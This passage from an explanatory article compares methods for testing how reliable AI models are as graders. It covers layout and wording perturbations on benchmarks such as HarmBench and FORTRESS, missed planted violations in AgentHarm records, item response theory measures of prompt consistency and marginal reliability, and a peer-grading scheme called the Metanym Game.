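Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout lowered results more than changes in wording did, except on FORTRESS. Layout changes lowered the result by 12 percentage points on HarmBench, but on PERSUADE they did not lower it compared with identical copies. Most of the tests also used only about ten items per grader, and a result of five out of ten has a 95% interval from 19% to 81%.

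The label flips are more worrying. On FORTRESS, the graders gave the expected verdict for 83% of identical copies but for only half of the answers that should have received the opposite verdict, which is no better than chance.

The AgentHarm results show that one grader can miss more violations while another wrongly flags more acceptable records. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations that Dev and colleagues planted in the agents' records, but wrongly flagged only 1 of 16 records edited to follow the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 acceptable records. Making these tests took a lot of human work, since people had to correct 14 of the 16 records with planted violations.

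### Treating each wording as a test question

Schools use item response theory to find out which exam questions distinguish strong students from weak ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies it to AI graders, treating each version of the grader's instructions as an exam question and each graded answer as a student.

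They gave seven models four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model:

chance of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (θ − βₖ)))

- θ is the quality of the graded answer, which is the same for all four versions.
- α is the discrimination of one version of the instructions.
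- βₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more with that version.

Suppose β₄ is 0.5, and two answers have qualities of 0 and 1. If α is 2, their chances of scoring at least 4 are 27% and 73%. If α is 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, so the scores are much weaker evidence of which answer is better.

The values of α and β are hard to compare across models because models use rating scales differently and some never give certain scores. Choi and colleagues therefore base their two main measures on the estimated qualities.

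**Prompt consistency.** For each version of the instructions, they group the answers by score and calculate how much the estimated quality varies within each group. They average this over the groups and then compare the four averages:

C = standard deviation of the four averages / mean of the four averages

If the averages are 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, C is about 0.07. A value up to 0.10 passes.

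**Marginal reliability.** This is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't uncertainty:

reliability = V(estimated quality) / [V(estimated quality) + average squared uncertainty]

A value of at least 0.7 passes.

Their results table covers 20 criteria for judging summaries, conversations, other AI responses and images, with 140 combinations of model and criterion. Only 15 combinations passed both tests. GPT-4o passed most often, on six criteria, and no model passed on any of the six image criteria. More detailed instructions generally made graders less sensitive to wording, and replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised their reliability.

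Prompt consistency doesn't detect a shift that affects every score equally. If a typing error made a grader add one point to every score, the same answers would still be grouped together, so C would be zero. The values of β would reveal the shift.

The reliability threshold is also questionable. Choi and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to grade. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that the value also depends on how much the graded answers differ. Zhu showed this with an older reliability coefficient, which measures how strongly the verdicts on different points of a checklist correlate. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied ten-point checklists to 180 science answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the points. The coefficient was 0.52 for both its verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the same error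 rate, making the answers more varied raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability below 0.7 may therefore mean only that the answers were very similar.

Choi and colleagues also compare the models with people. They calculate the gap in estimated quality between the answers that received the highest and lowest scores, then divide the model's gap by the human gap. The ratio was above 1 in nearly every case, which they interpret as a difference in how sensitive models and people are to quality. It may also mean that the models gave the top and bottom scores to fewer, more extreme answers.

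Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the model's quality estimates would have to move, on average, to have the same distribution as the human ones. It ignores which answer received which estimate, so a grader that ranked everything backwards could have a distance of zero. The correlations between individual scores, which are more informative, were 0.2 to 0.5 for text but close to zero for images, even though the models' reliability on images was 0.80 to 0.96. The models were reliably measuring something in the images that was apparently different from what people meant by image quality.

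### Models that grade one another

In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote passages and graded one another's work without an answer key. Each model wrote five paragraphs with blanks, and five sets of words to fill the blanks in each paragraph. Each set had to turn the paragraph into a true description of a different subject. For example, one paragraph about navigation described bacteria following a chemical gradient when filled with one set, and climbers following a slope when filled with another. The models then rated each passage from 1 to 10 on truth and on qualities such as beauty and intelligence.

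To find the best judges of truth, Nordfors put the ratings in a table with a row for each grader and a column for each passage. He subtracted each grader's average from that grader's row to remove differences in leniency. A method called singular value decomposition then finds the numbers that best fit

adjusted rating ≈ constant × grader's competence × passage's standing

Suppose three passages have standings of 1, 0 and −1. A grader with adjusted ratings of 2, 0 and −2 gets a high competence because those ratings follow the standings closely. A grader with ratings of 1, −2 and 1 gets a competence of zero because those ratings are unrelated to the standings. The method doesn't require an answer key because it estimates the standings from the same table, giving more weight to graders who agree with other highly weighted graders.

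A grader with ratings of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 ranks the passages correctly, but its competence score is only a quarter of the first grader's. Graders therefore score higher for using more of the scale as well as for being right.

To test stability, Nordfors showed each grader the passages next to the same reference work and varied the score stated for that work in the instructions, which was 5, 6, 7 or 8 on every criterion. Changing this reference score should move all the grader's scores up or down without changing their order. Nordfors measured consistency as the correlation between the scores a grader gave under different reference scores.

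Graders with similar consistency sometimes differed sharply in estimated competence. When rating truth, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally consistent (0.87 and 0.88), but their estimated competence was 0.10 and 0.61. GPT-4.1-mini may have repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, detected errors that the other graders missed, or used only a small part of the scale.

Nordfors gave each model a total score, the average of four ratings: the truth of its passages, their other qualities, its competence at judging truth and its consistency. The totals had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' results on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions with an answer key. This is impressive for a method without a key, but it is weaker evidence about grading than it seems:

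- Half of the total comes from the models' own writing. Competence at judging truth had a correlation of 0.87 with GPQA, and consistency 0.81.
- The models ranged from 44% to 81% on GPQA, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the best eight models, the correlation for consistency fell to 0.37.
- GPQA measures how well models answer questions, not how well they grade.
- A plain average of the ratings already had a correlation of 0.93, so the more elaborate method added little.

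Nordfors also points out that the correlation doesn't prove the method found the truth, since the ratings for qualities such as beauty correlated with GPQA at 0.95 on their own.

The competence estimates weren't very stable. On a scale where the reference model scores 7, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 4.68, 3.81 and 0.01 in three runs. In the third run, no single pattern of agreement stood out clearly. Nordfors therefore recommends combining the runs.

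He also tested how the method scores dissent, using an artificial grader that copied the group's consensus exactly. When he reversed the grader's verdicts on a fifth of the passages, its competence score fell from 5.15 to 3.79. The score would have fallen just as much if the group had been wrong about all of those passages.

Nordfors warns that "consistency cannot certify truth", because a grader can consistently hold a private misconception. He uses agreement between graders to judge competence only on factual questions, where he assumes that truth is the one thing good graders share. That assumption is doubtful for language models, because different models often make the same mistakes. On criteria such as beauty, graders may agree only because they follow the same convention. To avoid rewarding conformity, he weights graders on these criteria by their consistency instead, but a grader with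 consistently bad taste still gets a high weight.

### What each method can detect

| Problem | Norman and colleagues | Judge Reliability Harness | Item response theory | Metanym Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores change on exact repeats | Yes | Yes | Not separately from wording | Not separately from the reference score |
| Scores depend on the order of answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scores depend on how the instructions are worded | No | No | Yes | Only for the reference score |
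| Scores depend on an answer's layout | No | Yes | No | No |
| The grader misses real differences | With correct labels | Yes | With human ratings | If the other graders notice them |
| The grader has a steady, mistaken standard | With correct labels | If an edit targets it | With human ratings | On facts, if the other graders don't share it |
| All the graders share a mistake | With correct labels | If an edit targets it | With human ratings | No |

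An organiser who compares answers in pairs could start by showing the AI grader each pair in both orders, with two versions of the instructions. These four judgments per pair reveal far more than four exact repeats would. The organiser could also add answers with planted errors, as when screening human graders, to test whether the grader notices real differences.

None of the four methods directly tests whether a grader can tell one criterion from another. Feuer and colleagues found that AI graders' scores for criteria such as correctness, completeness and style mostly had correlations above 0.93, so five separate scores may contain little more information than one. Asking for each score in a separate request may help, as this halved the halo effect in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

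Organisers also need to repeat the tests when a provider updates a model. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the two models in each pair differed in strictness, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.
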